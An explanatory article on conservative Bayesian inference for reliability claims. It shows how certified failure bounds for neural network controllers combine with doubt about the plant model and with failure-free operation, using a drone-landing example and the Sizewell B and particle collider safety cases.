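# Conservative Bayesian reliability claims: combining model-based certificates with doubt about the model

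## What a model-based certificate says and what it assumes

Conservative Bayesian inference is a method from software reliability research for deciding what failure rate one can claim for a system when the evidence is incomplete. An assessor states a few beliefs about the system, takes the least favourable view consistent with them, and revises that view as the system runs without failing. The method suits neural network controllers, the trained programs that steer some drones, aircraft and vehicles. Designers can now prove an upper bound on the probability that such a controller fails, but the proof holds only within a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. A claim about the real machine therefore has to combine the proved bound with the probability that the model is wrong and the machine's operating record.

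### The controller, the plant and the proof

As a delivery drone comes in to land on a pad, its sensors produce readings many times a second. Perception software turns the readings into an estimate of position and speed, and the controller turns the estimate into motor commands. Engineers call this a closed loop because each command moves the drone, which changes the readings on which the next command depends. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop as a chain of four functions: sensing, perception, control and physical movement. The sensing function also takes in a random draw from the environment, such as light or weather.

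The plant, in control engineering, is whatever the controller acts on. A plant model describes it mathematically, random disturbances included. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use a common form:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), ω(t))

Here x(t) is the state of the system at step t, u(t) is the controller's command, and ω(t) is a disturbance drawn afresh at each step from a fixed probability distribution. The modeller also specifies the possible starting states, the unsafe states (a collision) and the target states (the drone at rest on the pad). Once all this is fixed, the probability of a collision has a definite value, but it usually can't be computed exactly.

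A certificate is a proof that, under model M, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon is at most y. The horizon is the length of run that the proof covers, and y is the certified bound. In *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) construct certificates for runs of limited and unlimited length.

The proof usually uses a function V that gives every state a non-negative score, which can be thought of as a measure of danger. Badings and colleagues require the score to be at most 1 wherever a run may begin and at least 1/y at every unsafe state. Everywhere in between, until the drone reaches the target, the average score after one more step must be lower than the present score by some fixed amount. A collision would therefore require the score to climb from 1 to 1/y even though it falls on average at each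 step. A gambler who starts with £1, plays games that are at best fair and cannot go into debt has at most a one in a million chance of ever holding £1 million. The same inequality caps the probability of a collision at y. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale, and this kind of proof a supermartingale certificate.

There are infinitely many states, so a computer cannot check these conditions at each one. Badings and colleagues divide the states into small cells, check a stricter condition at one point in each cell, and use a limit on how steeply the functions can change to extend the result to the rest of the cell. This is hard when y is small. At y = 10⁻⁶, the score V has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, so V is very steep and the cells have to be tiny. Taking the logarithm of the score reduces the rise to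 about 13.8. With that change and better estimates of steepness, they proved success probabilities as high as 99.9999%, which is a certified bound of 10⁻⁶ on the probability of failure.

A certificate gives an upper bound on the failure probability in the model, and the actual probability in the model may be far lower. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) trained a controller and its certificate together for a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which had to move safely from near-hover to forward flight. After about 23 hours of computation, they had proved that the controller succeeds with probability at least 0.95, and it succeeded every time in simulation.

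### What the model fixes

Such a proof is only about the model M. In M, the function f describes how the drone responds to its motors. If a propeller is worn or the parcel is heavier than the modeller assumed, f no longer describes the real drone, and the certificate doesn't cover it.

The assumption about how disturbances are distributed is stronger than it looks. Badings and colleagues take the set of possible disturbances to be bounded, as is standard, so a gust stronger than any in the set has probability zero. They also draw each disturbance independently of the last, whereas a real gust can push the same way for several seconds. A modeller can build this persistence into the state, but only if they anticipate it.

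The model may leave out sensors altogether. In the set-ups of Badings and Kong, the controller receives the true state, so the model omits problems such as glare on the lens or a biased altimeter unless somebody adds them. Peper and colleagues include the camera, but must then estimate its error rates from recorded runs.

The claim is also limited to the specified starting states. A certificate for approaches that begin within five metres of the pad's centre line gives no bound for one that begins eight metres from it. The certificate accounts for other agents, such as a child running onto the pad or a second drone, only if the modeller has specified how they behave, including how they react to a descending drone.

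Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a proof about software applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match reality no matter how good the proof is. Other branches of engineering allow for such a mismatch with a margin, for example by building a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Littlewood and Strigini saw little prospect of doing this for software, which often has no clear equivalent of load. They also observed that proofs can contain errors, and that learning that a proof is wrong gives no information about the true failure rate, which might be very low or very high. The same is true of learning that a plant model is wrong.

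### Three probabilities that look alike

Work on certified controllers is full of probabilities close to 0 or 1, and readers easily take one for another.

The certified bound y concerns chance in how the system behaves. Even someone who knew M to be exactly right could not predict whether the next landing will meet a fatal run of gusts. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues call this aleatory uncertainty and contrast it with epistemic uncertainty, the assessor's incomplete knowledge of the system. Further study can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not the randomness of the gusts.

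When designers check a certificate's conditions on only a sample of states, the result comes with a statistical confidence. The exhaustive method of Kong and colleagues is practical only up to about five state variables, because the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of variables. For larger systems they test randomly chosen states. On a ten-variable problem with a million samples, they obtained a failure bound of 6 × 10⁻⁶ with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹. The 10⁻⁹ is the chance that the random sample was misleading, not the probability of failure. Making it much smaller takes few extra samples, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of its inverse. The confidence applies only to the claim that the conditions hold everywhere except on a region with at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ of the sampling probability. The bound of 6 × 10⁻⁶ stands only if they hold in that region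 as well, and even a region that small can lie on the path that most landings take.

Usage in conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses recorded runs to bound how badly the next run will go, does not clarify the terminology. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call δ a failure probability and 1 − δ a confidence in their survey, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. There δ is the chance that the next run breaks the bound, provided it comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

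None of these figures shows whether M describes the real drone. The proof of y = 10⁻⁶ can be correct even if M uses wind data from the wrong site. M is adequate if the proof's assumptions hold in reality well enough for the bound to apply to the real drone. The probability that M is adequate is the assessor's own judgement.

Peper and colleagues are unusual in keeping three quantities separate. β bounds the probability of an unsafe run in the model. α is the chance that the training data were misleading about the camera's error rates, and γ is the doubt that remains, after fresh data, about whether the model still covers those error rates in a new place. Part of M remains untested even with γ, because they treat the physical dynamics as known.

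### Classical and Bayesian confidence

The α and the γ of Peper and colleagues differ in kind as well as in subject, because "confidence" has two meanings in statistics.

Classical statisticians treat a system's failure probability as a fixed unknown number, which cannot itself have a probability. For them, 99% confidence means that someone who used the method repeatedly would make a false claim at most 1% of the time. Bayesians use probability to measure belief. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, which spreads belief over the possible failure probabilities. After a test, the assessor multiplies the weight on each possible value by the probability of the observed results if that value were true, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The result is the posterior. A confidence of 99% now means that the assessor gives the claim itself a probability of 0.99, and the remaining 0.01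 is the doubt. A probability that a plant model is adequate makes sense only in this Bayesian reading, because the model's adequacy is a fixed fact with no repetitions to count.

In a standard example, a system has met 4,602 demands (occasions on which it had to act) without failing. If its probability of failure on demand (pfd) were 10⁻³, the chance of this record would be 0.999 to the power 4,602, or about 0.01, and a worse system would have a smaller chance. A classical statistician therefore claims with 99% confidence that the pfd is no greater than 10⁻³. Bishop and colleagues give the same figures but interpret them as a 0.01 probability that the pfd exceeds 10⁻³. That is a Bayesian statement, so it needs a prior. A uniform prior, which treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives a doubt of 0.999 to the power 4,603, which is almost the same. An assessor who began with a poor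 opinion of the system would have more doubt after the same record.

The same record supports different pfds at different confidence levels, so a pfd quoted without its confidence means very little. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, pointed out that the 4,602 demands that support a pfd of 10⁻³ also support 0.5 × 10⁻³ at 90% confidence, or 0.15 × 10⁻³ at 50%.

All these figures depend on assumptions. The oracle, whatever decides whether a run succeeded, must never be wrong. The tests must follow the operational profile, which is how often each situation occurs in real use. The runs must be independent and identically distributed, so each has the same failure probability and none affects another.

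### Why testing alone falls short

Testing gives confidence without a plant model, but the amount of testing required makes it hard to do without the certificate. At 99% confidence, the number of failure-free demands needed is about 4.6 divided by the pfd one wants to claim, so claiming a pfd ten times lower takes ten times as much testing.

This is practical for modest claims. The software protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain originally needed a pfd of 10⁻⁴. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence, and the regulators settled for 10⁻³. Extensive testing after licensing then supported 10⁻³ at high confidence.

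The usual requirement for critical flight systems in civil aviation is much stricter, at a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. This is less extreme than it sounds, because Littlewood and Strigini estimate that it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each hour counts as a demand, the calculation that gave 4,602 failure-free demands now gives 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 525,000 years.

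Two papers from 1993 established this limit. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian methods to show that an observer who starts from complete ignorance, and then sees a system run for some period without failure, should give even odds that it will survive another period of the same length. The observer must therefore see 10⁹ hours of failure-free operation before giving even odds on another 10⁹ hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion by classical methods. If a system fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, seeing just one failure would take about 1.14 million years on average with a single copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

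Repairing faults as testing finds them does not make the method practical, because the frequent faults are removed first and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs and estimated that exposing the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing takes 16 days. The exception does not cover flight controllers, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

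Cheap computing has since widened that exception. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that very long simulated tests had become feasible, but thought that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle would then limit what could be claimed. They also said they had never named a fixed figure beyond which no claim is possible. What one can claim depends on the system and on the evidence one can gather.

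In their 1993 analysis, Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. Such an observer has to believe in the million hours more or less from the start, and needs a sound reason to. A certificate could provide that reason. It can support failure probabilities far below any that testing could, but it depends on M.

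### A drone-landing controller

Suppose the delivery drone's controller has a certificate of at most y = 10⁻⁶ collisions per landing, about the smallest bound that Badings and colleagues proved. Each landing counts as one demand. The proof covers every state in the model and involves no sampling, so the bound needs no statistical confidence level. An assessor has reviewed the plant model, including its wind data and thrust measurements, and puts the probability that the model is inadequate at 0.01. Both numbers are illustrative.

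Strictly, the doubt x is the probability that the true collision probability exceeds y. An inadequate model might still overestimate the risk, so setting x to 0.01, the probability that the model is wrong, is slightly cautious. The assessor's confidence in the bound is then 0.99. To support a bound of 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence by testing alone, the drone would have to make about 4.6 million landings without a collision. At one landing every five minutes, day and night, that would take 44 years. The certificate provides the same bound before the first flight, but in the one case in a hundred where the model is wrong, it puts no limit on the collision probability.

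## Why doubt about the model dominates the claim

The drone can collide in two circumstances. Either the plant model is adequate and the drone meets one of the rare runs of disturbances that the certificate allows for, or the model is inadequate and the certificate guarantees nothing. The law of total probability adds the two, each weighted by how likely its circumstance is:

P(failure) = P(failure | model adequate)(1 − x) + P(failure | model inadequate)x

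For the drone, the certificate caps P(failure | model adequate), the probability of a collision on a landing given that the model is adequate, at 10⁻⁶. It does not limit P(failure | model inadequate). If the probability x that the model is inadequate is 0.01, the two cases contribute about equally to the risk when a drone with an inadequate model collides on one landing in 10,000. If it collides more often, most of the risk comes from the possibility that the model is inadequate.

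### The chance that an argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied the same formula to global catastrophes, for which scientists often calculate tiny probabilities. A calculated probability of one in a billion is the probability of the catastrophe if the scientists' argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the calculated figure. The same chance of a flaw would barely change a large estimate, moving 10% to perhaps 10.001%.

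Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty can in general lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. The same is true of the drone's estimate of 10⁻⁶. If the wind data exaggerate the gusts, the true collision probability may be well under 10⁻⁶, but that means at most one fewer collision per million landings, whereas understated gusts could add thousands of times that many. Ord and colleagues also apply similar doubt to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the calculated one in a billion should be taken at face value, the other 10% still raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

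Risk analysts usually sort their doubts into model uncertainty (which equations to use) and parameter uncertainty (which numbers to put in them). Ord and colleagues found this too crude, because it has no place for slips in the calculation or for a failure of the background theory. They divide an argument into theory, model and calculation:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

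For the drone, the theory includes the aerodynamics of rotors, the model includes this drone's thrust and this site's wind, and the calculation is the proof and the software that checked it. Allowing for a range of parcel weights deals with one parameter, but it doesn't correct a model that ignores the cushion of air between a landing drone and the pad. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test made a mistake of this kind in 1954. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

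The value of x also depends on the calculation, because an error in the proof could leave the true failure probability above y. An assessor who has reviewed only the plant model should increase x to allow for such an error. The running example treats this increase as negligible and keeps x at 0.01.

Ord and colleagues gathered what evidence they could, all from 2008 or earlier, on how often scientific arguments contain errors. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 articles in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model gave an estimate of 100 to 1,000 in every 100,000 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff got about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding and transcription.

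These error rates are loose proxies for the soundness of a certificate. Many rounding errors are harmless, many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, and a computer checking a proof does not make the mistakes a tired nurse makes. A better measure would be how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting that data. Still, given these rates, an assessor would struggle to defend a doubt as low as one in a million about any long argument.

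### The collider safety reports

Ord and colleagues used particle accelerators as a test case. Some critics feared that high-energy collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists put the risk from strange matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Their reasoning took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that bound.

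The safety case did have a flaw. It rested partly on the observation that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, yet the Moon and the stars are still there. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers can exist only where planets and stars have survived, so survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Their corrected calculation bounded the risk at 10⁻¹² per year. As far as anyone can tell, the flaw was harmless, but the experts had missed it while relying on the argument.

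Giddings and Mangano concluded in 2008 that black holes posed no significant risk at the more powerful Large Hadron Collider. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord and colleagues considered the chance that the argument was flawed. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw was only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought that nobody had yet justified so low a figure, and that the safety report should not be the last word.

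The numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on the least certain of them, the chance of disaster given a flaw. A physicist who expects collider black holes to be harmless under almost any theory would put that chance far below 0.15%. That is a reason to argue about this number, which stays the same even if the calculated risk is lowered from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴⁰.

### A bound from one stated belief

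Bishop and colleagues derived a formula of the same form by asking how much one can conclude from a single belief. Let p be the system's unknown pfd. For an assessor with a complete prior for p, the probability of failure on the next demand is the mean of that prior. Few assessors can supply a complete prior. Suppose an assessor will say only that p is at most y with probability 1 − x.

That statement divides the assessor's belief into two blocks. A block of size 1 − x lies somewhere between 0 and y. It adds most to the mean if all of it sits at y, where it contributes (1 − x)y. The remaining block, of size x, lies somewhere between y and 1. It adds most if all of it sits at 1, where the system fails on every demand, and there it contributes x. Hence:

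P(failure) ≤ (1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

The assessor's stated belief does not rule out this arrangement, so it cannot justify a smaller figure. For the drone, the bound is 0.010001, or about one collision in a hundred landings, which is ten thousand times the certified figure.

The formula treats x and y alike, so the larger one mostly determines the result. If the designers improved the certificate tenfold, to 10⁻⁷, the claim would fall only from 0.010001 to 0.0100001. Even a proof that the drone never collides in the model would leave it at 0.01. Halving the doubt would nearly halve the claim. Extra engineering time is therefore better used on the wind data than on the proof.

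In an example that Bishop and colleagues take from ordinary safety practice, an assessor who needs to claim a pfd of 10⁻³ gathers evidence for 10⁻⁴, hoping that the margin will cover any remaining doubt. Under the bound, this works only if the assessor is at least 99.91% confident in 10⁻⁴. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright had already published the same bound and example in *Confidence* (2007). They added that a claim of 10⁻⁵ would take more than 99.999% confidence, and doubted that real experts would ever express that much confidence or be believed if they did. Littlewood and Strigini cite a far stricter requirement, a pfd of 10⁻⁹ for a protection system in the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor. Under the bound, the assessor's doubt would have to be below one in a billion.

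Bishop and colleagues themselves thought the bound too conservative to be useful on its own, but they showed that it quickly becomes less conservative once the system has run for a while without failing.

### When an inadequate model does not mean certain failure

The bound assumes that a drone with an inadequate model collides on every landing, which is hard to believe. A drone designed with wind data from the wrong site would probably land safely most of the time but crash more often than it should.

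Experts asked for their full range of beliefs about a system's pfd do not assign all their doubt to certain failure. Bloomfield and colleagues described a safety-critical system to 12 specialists and asked them to judge its pfd. Three had serious doubts and gave very high failure rates. The others were about 90% confident that the pfd was below 0.01, and the mean of their beliefs was about 0.01. The worst-case bound, which assigns the remaining 10% to certain failure, gives 0.109. Most of these experts evidently thought that if the system missed the target, it would not miss by much. An assessor may make the same assumption only with a reason for it, and a certificate that no longer applies does not provide one.

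Suppose, then, that separate evidence limits the probability of failure under an inadequate model to w. The claim becomes:

P(failure) ≤ (1 − x)y + xw

With w = 0.01, the drone's claim falls by a factor of a hundred, to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, although neither the certificate nor the doubt has changed. Doubt about the model still dominates the claim until w falls to about 10⁻⁴.

Bloomfield and colleagues mention the shortcut of assuming that the original figure is wrong by at most a factor of 100. For the drone, this would make w equal to 10⁻⁴ and the claim about 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. They warned that such assumptions are harder to defend, and this one is hard to defend for a certificate because there is no reason for the damage to scale with y. A worn propeller is just as dangerous whether the designers proved a bound of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹.

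A better source for w is a safeguard that works separately from the controller. The drone might carry a simple monitor, with its own rangefinder, that breaks off the landing if the drone strays from its approach path. If trials with real drones showed that at most one in a hundred stray approaches still ended in a collision, and if every collision began with the drone straying, the engineers could set w at 0.01. They could not use a figure from simulating the monitor inside the plant model, because w applies only when that model is inadequate, and the simulated figure would then be unreliable too.

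Real trials can mislead too. A gust that is too strong for the model may also be too strong for the drone to climb away from, so a monitor that works well in calm air may fail in such a gust. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, rejected claims of extremely high reliability that assumed complete independence between two different software systems. The formula with w does not need independence, because w is already a probability given that the model is inadequate. It does need evidence gathered under the kinds of conditions that would make the model fail, and nobody can list all of those in advance.

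The black hole analysis by Giddings and Mangano shows how to build such a bound. They began with the theory that any black hole made in a collider would evaporate at once, but also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars in case that theory was wrong. If stable black holes could consume the Earth quickly, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed these dense stars long ago, yet astronomers can see that the stars have lasted. This evidence still counts if the evaporation theory fails, because the ages of the stars do not depend on it.

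The assessor may also doubt w, and the bound of Bishop and colleagues can account for this. If the assessor is only 95% confident that the collision probability under an inadequate model is at most 0.01, the worst case for the other 5% is again certain failure. The value of w then becomes 0.05 + 0.01 − 0.0005 = 0.0595, and the drone's claim rises from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to about 6 × 10⁻⁴.

### The residual doubt at Sizewell B

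British regulators had to decide how to handle this kind of doubt when they licensed the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. Its protection system had a primary part that ran on software and a simpler secondary part built from hard-wired electronics. According to Littlewood, the whole system was required to have a pfd of 10⁻⁷, initially made up of 10⁻⁴ for the software and 10⁻³ for the hardware.

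The Independent reported an open letter in which the British Computer Society called the software too long and complex to be completely reliable. A 1991 ministerial answer in the UK Parliament's *Sizewell B* record stated that the nuclear inspectorate would not let the software operate until the power company had made an acceptable safety case. The regulators could relax the software's figure from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ because a review of the safety case for the wider plant found that the secondary hardware system merited a stronger claim. The hardware's figure went from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. The combined figure is still 10⁻⁷ if the two systems fail independently, which is easier to accept for software and hardware than for two programs.

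According to Bishop and colleagues, the assessors' informal reasoning was that they were reasonably confident in 10⁻⁴, so they would claim only 10⁻³ and treat that as the true value. The bound justifies this if confidence in 10⁻⁴ is 99.91%, but the licensing process never established how confident anyone was. Littlewood asked what happens to the other 10% if the regulator is 90% confident. In the worst case, that 10% doubt raises the claim to 0.10009, about 100 times the accepted 10⁻³.

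The regulators' 10⁻³ holds at 90% confidence if w is no more than 0.0091, which means that software that missed the 10⁻⁴ target would still have to fail no more than about once in 110 demands. The regulators may well have believed this, since they had extensive analysis of the program and of how its makers produced it, but stating the belief would have let others examine it.

By 2007, Littlewood knew of no reported software failures at Sizewell B. This is reassuring but not strong evidence, because a reactor's protection system seldom has to act.

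In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues asked for official guidance to formally recognise how much confidence a risk assessment deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give a recent answer in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, which sets out a method for building and checking safety arguments. For each remaining doubt, assessors weigh the likelihood that they have misjudged it against its worst consequences. They may ignore negligible doubts, and minor ones if there are few enough, or they can quantify a doubt and carry it through the calculation. They must remove or mitigate any doubt that exceeds the threshold by itself. If the drone's operator needs a collision probability near 10⁻⁶, a 1% doubt about the plant model is well over that threshold.

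## Conservative Bayesian inference: how failure-free operation reduces the doubt

The claim of one collision in a hundred landings assumes that a drone with an inadequate plant model collides every time, and a single safe landing disproves that assumption. The assessor's claim after that landing depends on which other collision rates the 1% doubt could cover. A drone that collides on half its landings will often land safely once, and a drone that collides once in a thousand landings will usually land safely hundreds of times before it collides.

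Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) makes this reasoning exact. The assessor first states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. For the drone, the only such belief is that, with probability 0.99, the collision probability is at most 10⁻⁶. Infinitely many priors fit this belief, differing in how they spread the 0.99 at or below 10⁻⁶ and the 0.01 above it. Bayes' rule updates each prior on the operating record, and the assessor reports the least favourable value that any posterior gives for the quantity being claimed. The assessor cannot check infinitely many priors one at a time, so each use of the method needs a theorem that identifies the worst one.

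Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, trace CBI to the 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues that supplied the bound for an untested system. Researchers have since proved theorems for several kinds of claim, mainly about the expected failure probability, the confidence that the failure probability is below some bound, and the chance of completing a given number of future runs without failure.

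### The trouble with a convenient prior

An assessor who could write down a complete prior would not need to search for a worst case. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, sets out one common way to choose a prior, the principle of indifference. Under this principle, someone with no prior knowledge of a quantity should spread belief evenly over its possible values. For a pfd, this gives the uniform prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts extra weight near 0 and 1. The arithmetic is easy with either prior, and after n failure-free demands the expected pfd is 1/(n + 2) under the uniform prior and 1/(2n + 2) under the Jeffreys prior.

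The choice between a uniform and a Jeffreys prior hardly matters when a system has failed many times. After 50 failures, the two estimates differ by about 1%. With no failures, the uniform prior gives twice the Jeffreys estimate, whether the system has handled a thousand demands or a million. Zhao and colleagues consider the main danger of convenient priors to be that, when there are few or no failures, the conclusion is sensitive to assumptions the assessor never had evidence for.

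An even spread is not neutral either, because the probability it gives the drone's certified bound depends on the choice of scale, not on evidence about the drone. The uniform prior gives the bound a one in a million chance of holding, because the values up to 10⁻⁶ make up a millionth of the range. Spreading belief evenly over the powers of ten from 10⁻⁹ to 1 would give it a one in three chance.

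Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much a conclusion can depend on the shape of a prior. They took the uniform prior and kept only the probabilities it gives to a pfd of at most 10⁻⁶, to one between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and to one above 10⁻⁴. They then worked out how many failure-free demands would justify a 99% chance of surviving the next 46. The full uniform prior requires 4,602 demands, while the worst prior with the same three probabilities requires 46,861. An assessor who used the uniform prior but believed only those three probabilities would be relying on its shape in place of about nine-tenths of the testing.

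Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, note that even regulatory documents suggest such shortcuts. They think these shortcuts can lead assessors to arguments that are mathematically correct but start from premises the assessors cannot justify. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* concludes that using Bayesian statistics is not in itself a reason to require less driving on real roads. Any reduction in testing has to come from real prior knowledge, which for the drone means the certificate and the review of its plant model.

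### The expected failure probability

The probability of a collision on the next landing is the mean of the assessor's posterior. A drone with collision probability p makes n safe landings in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a prior f(p) gives, after n safe landings:

P(collision on next landing) = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ f(p) dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) dp

Bishop and colleagues asked which prior makes this largest, among those that put probability 1 − x at or below y. They proved that that prior again has only two points. It still has mass 1 − x at y, as it did before testing, but the mass x is now at some point z between y and 1.

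The proof writes the posterior mean as one minus a ratio, with the average of (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ as the numerator and the average of (1 − p)ⁿ as the denominator. It then replaces each block of belief, the one below y and the one above, with a single point chosen to keep the numerator the same. By a standard inequality about averages of powers, this cannot reduce the denominator, so the ratio cannot rise and the posterior mean cannot fall. Since the result never becomes more favourable, the search can ignore every prior with more than two points.

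The lower point goes at y, because moving it up towards y raises the mean in two ways. It makes that version of the drone more dangerous, and it makes the safe record slightly less probable for that version, which shifts belief towards the worse one. Raising the upper point, z, means more collisions in future for the doubtful version, but it also makes the safe record less probable, so the record counts more heavily against that version. At z = 1, one safe landing rules the doubtful version out, while at z = y it is no worse than the certificate promises.

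The worst z lies in between, at roughly 1/n above y. A drone that collides once in n landings on average has about a 37% chance of completing n landings safely, so it is dangerous but still quite compatible with the record. The worst z is about 0.01 after 100 landings and about 0.0001 after 10,000. As safe landings accumulate, a collision probability much above the certified bound becomes hard to reconcile with the record, so the worst z approaches y.

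In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 99% confident that a system's pfd is at most 0.0005. Before any testing, the assessor can claim only a pfd of 0.010495. After 50 failure-free demands, the claim improves to 0.000573, which is within 15% of 0.0005. On their own, the 50 demands would support only a pfd of about 0.09 at 99% confidence. They are enough here because the assessor already had good reason to believe that the pfd was at most 0.0005, and needed the tests only to rule out the very high pfds possible in the remaining 1%.

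A short formula gives nearly the same answers. Let u be the distance from y to z. With the two-point prior, the claim exceeds y by

u · x(1 − z)ⁿ / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ]

Dropping the second term of the denominator makes this slightly larger. The ratio (1 − z)ⁿ/(1 − y)ⁿ is at most e⁻ⁿᵘ, where e is about 2.718, so the excess is at most x/(1 − x) times ue⁻ⁿᵘ. That product is greatest when u = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en). Hence:

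P(failure on next run) ≤ y + x / ((1 − x)en)

Every approximation errs on the cautious side, and the errors are small when y and x are small and n is large. In the example with 50 demands, the formula gives 0.000574 instead of 0.000573.

For the drone, with y = 10⁻⁶ and x = 0.01, the first safe landing reduces the claim from 0.01 to about 0.0025. The claim falls to about 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ after 100 safe landings, 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ after 1,000 and 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ after 10,000. After about 3,700 safe landings, which take 13 days at one landing every five minutes, the doubt about the model and the certified bound each contribute about 10⁻⁶ to the claim. An assessor with a uniform prior and no certificate would need half a million safe landings, or nearly five years at the same rate, to reach the same expected collision probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

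The landings have to be real, not simulated inside the plant model. They reduce the doubt less than the falling claim suggests. In the worst case, the probability that the drone is worse than certified drops from 1% to about 0.37%, whether after 100 landings or 10,000. The claim keeps falling because a longer record puts a tighter limit on how dangerous an inadequate model can be. Operation thus limits the failure probability when the model is wrong, as the separate safeguard did through w, without anyone having to list the ways the model might fail.

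The initial doubt still matters because the excess is nearly proportional to it. If the assessor had started with 10% doubt, the claim after 1,000 landings would be about 4 × 10⁻⁵, more than eight times as high.

### Confidence in a bound

A safety requirement may instead be to show, with high confidence, that the failure probability is below a bound p. Zhao and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem with autonomous vehicles in mind, writing ε for y and θ for 1 − x. Their assessor also believes that the failure probability cannot be lower than some floor. Zhao and colleagues suggest a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ fatal accidents per mile, because a vehicle with perfect software can still burst a tyre on a motorway.

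For a bound p above y and a record of n failure-free runs, the lowest confidence that any admissible prior can give is:

(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − p)ⁿ]

For any p below y, the lowest confidence is zero. For other values of p, the proof has three stages. The first divides the assessor's belief into three ranges: up to y, from y to p, and above p. By the mean value theorem for integrals, all the belief in each range can be moved to a suitable point without changing the posterior confidence, so no prior needs more than three points. The second stage removes the middle point. Belief between y and p supports the claim, but the assessor has not stated that any lies there, so the worst prior has it above p instead. The third stage places the two remaining points. The favourable point goes at y, where it makes the safe record least probable, and the unfavourable point goes immediately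 above p, where it makes the record most probable.

Before the drone's first landing, the assessor is 99% confident that the collision probability is at most 10⁻⁵, and just as confident that it is at most 10⁻⁶. Yet the drone's expected collision rate is still one in a hundred, because confidence depends only on how much belief lies beyond the bound, not on how far beyond it. The confidence is 99% whether the remaining 1% stands for a drone that collides slightly more than once in 100,000 landings or for one that collides every time, but the expected number of collisions is more than 9,000 times higher in the second case.

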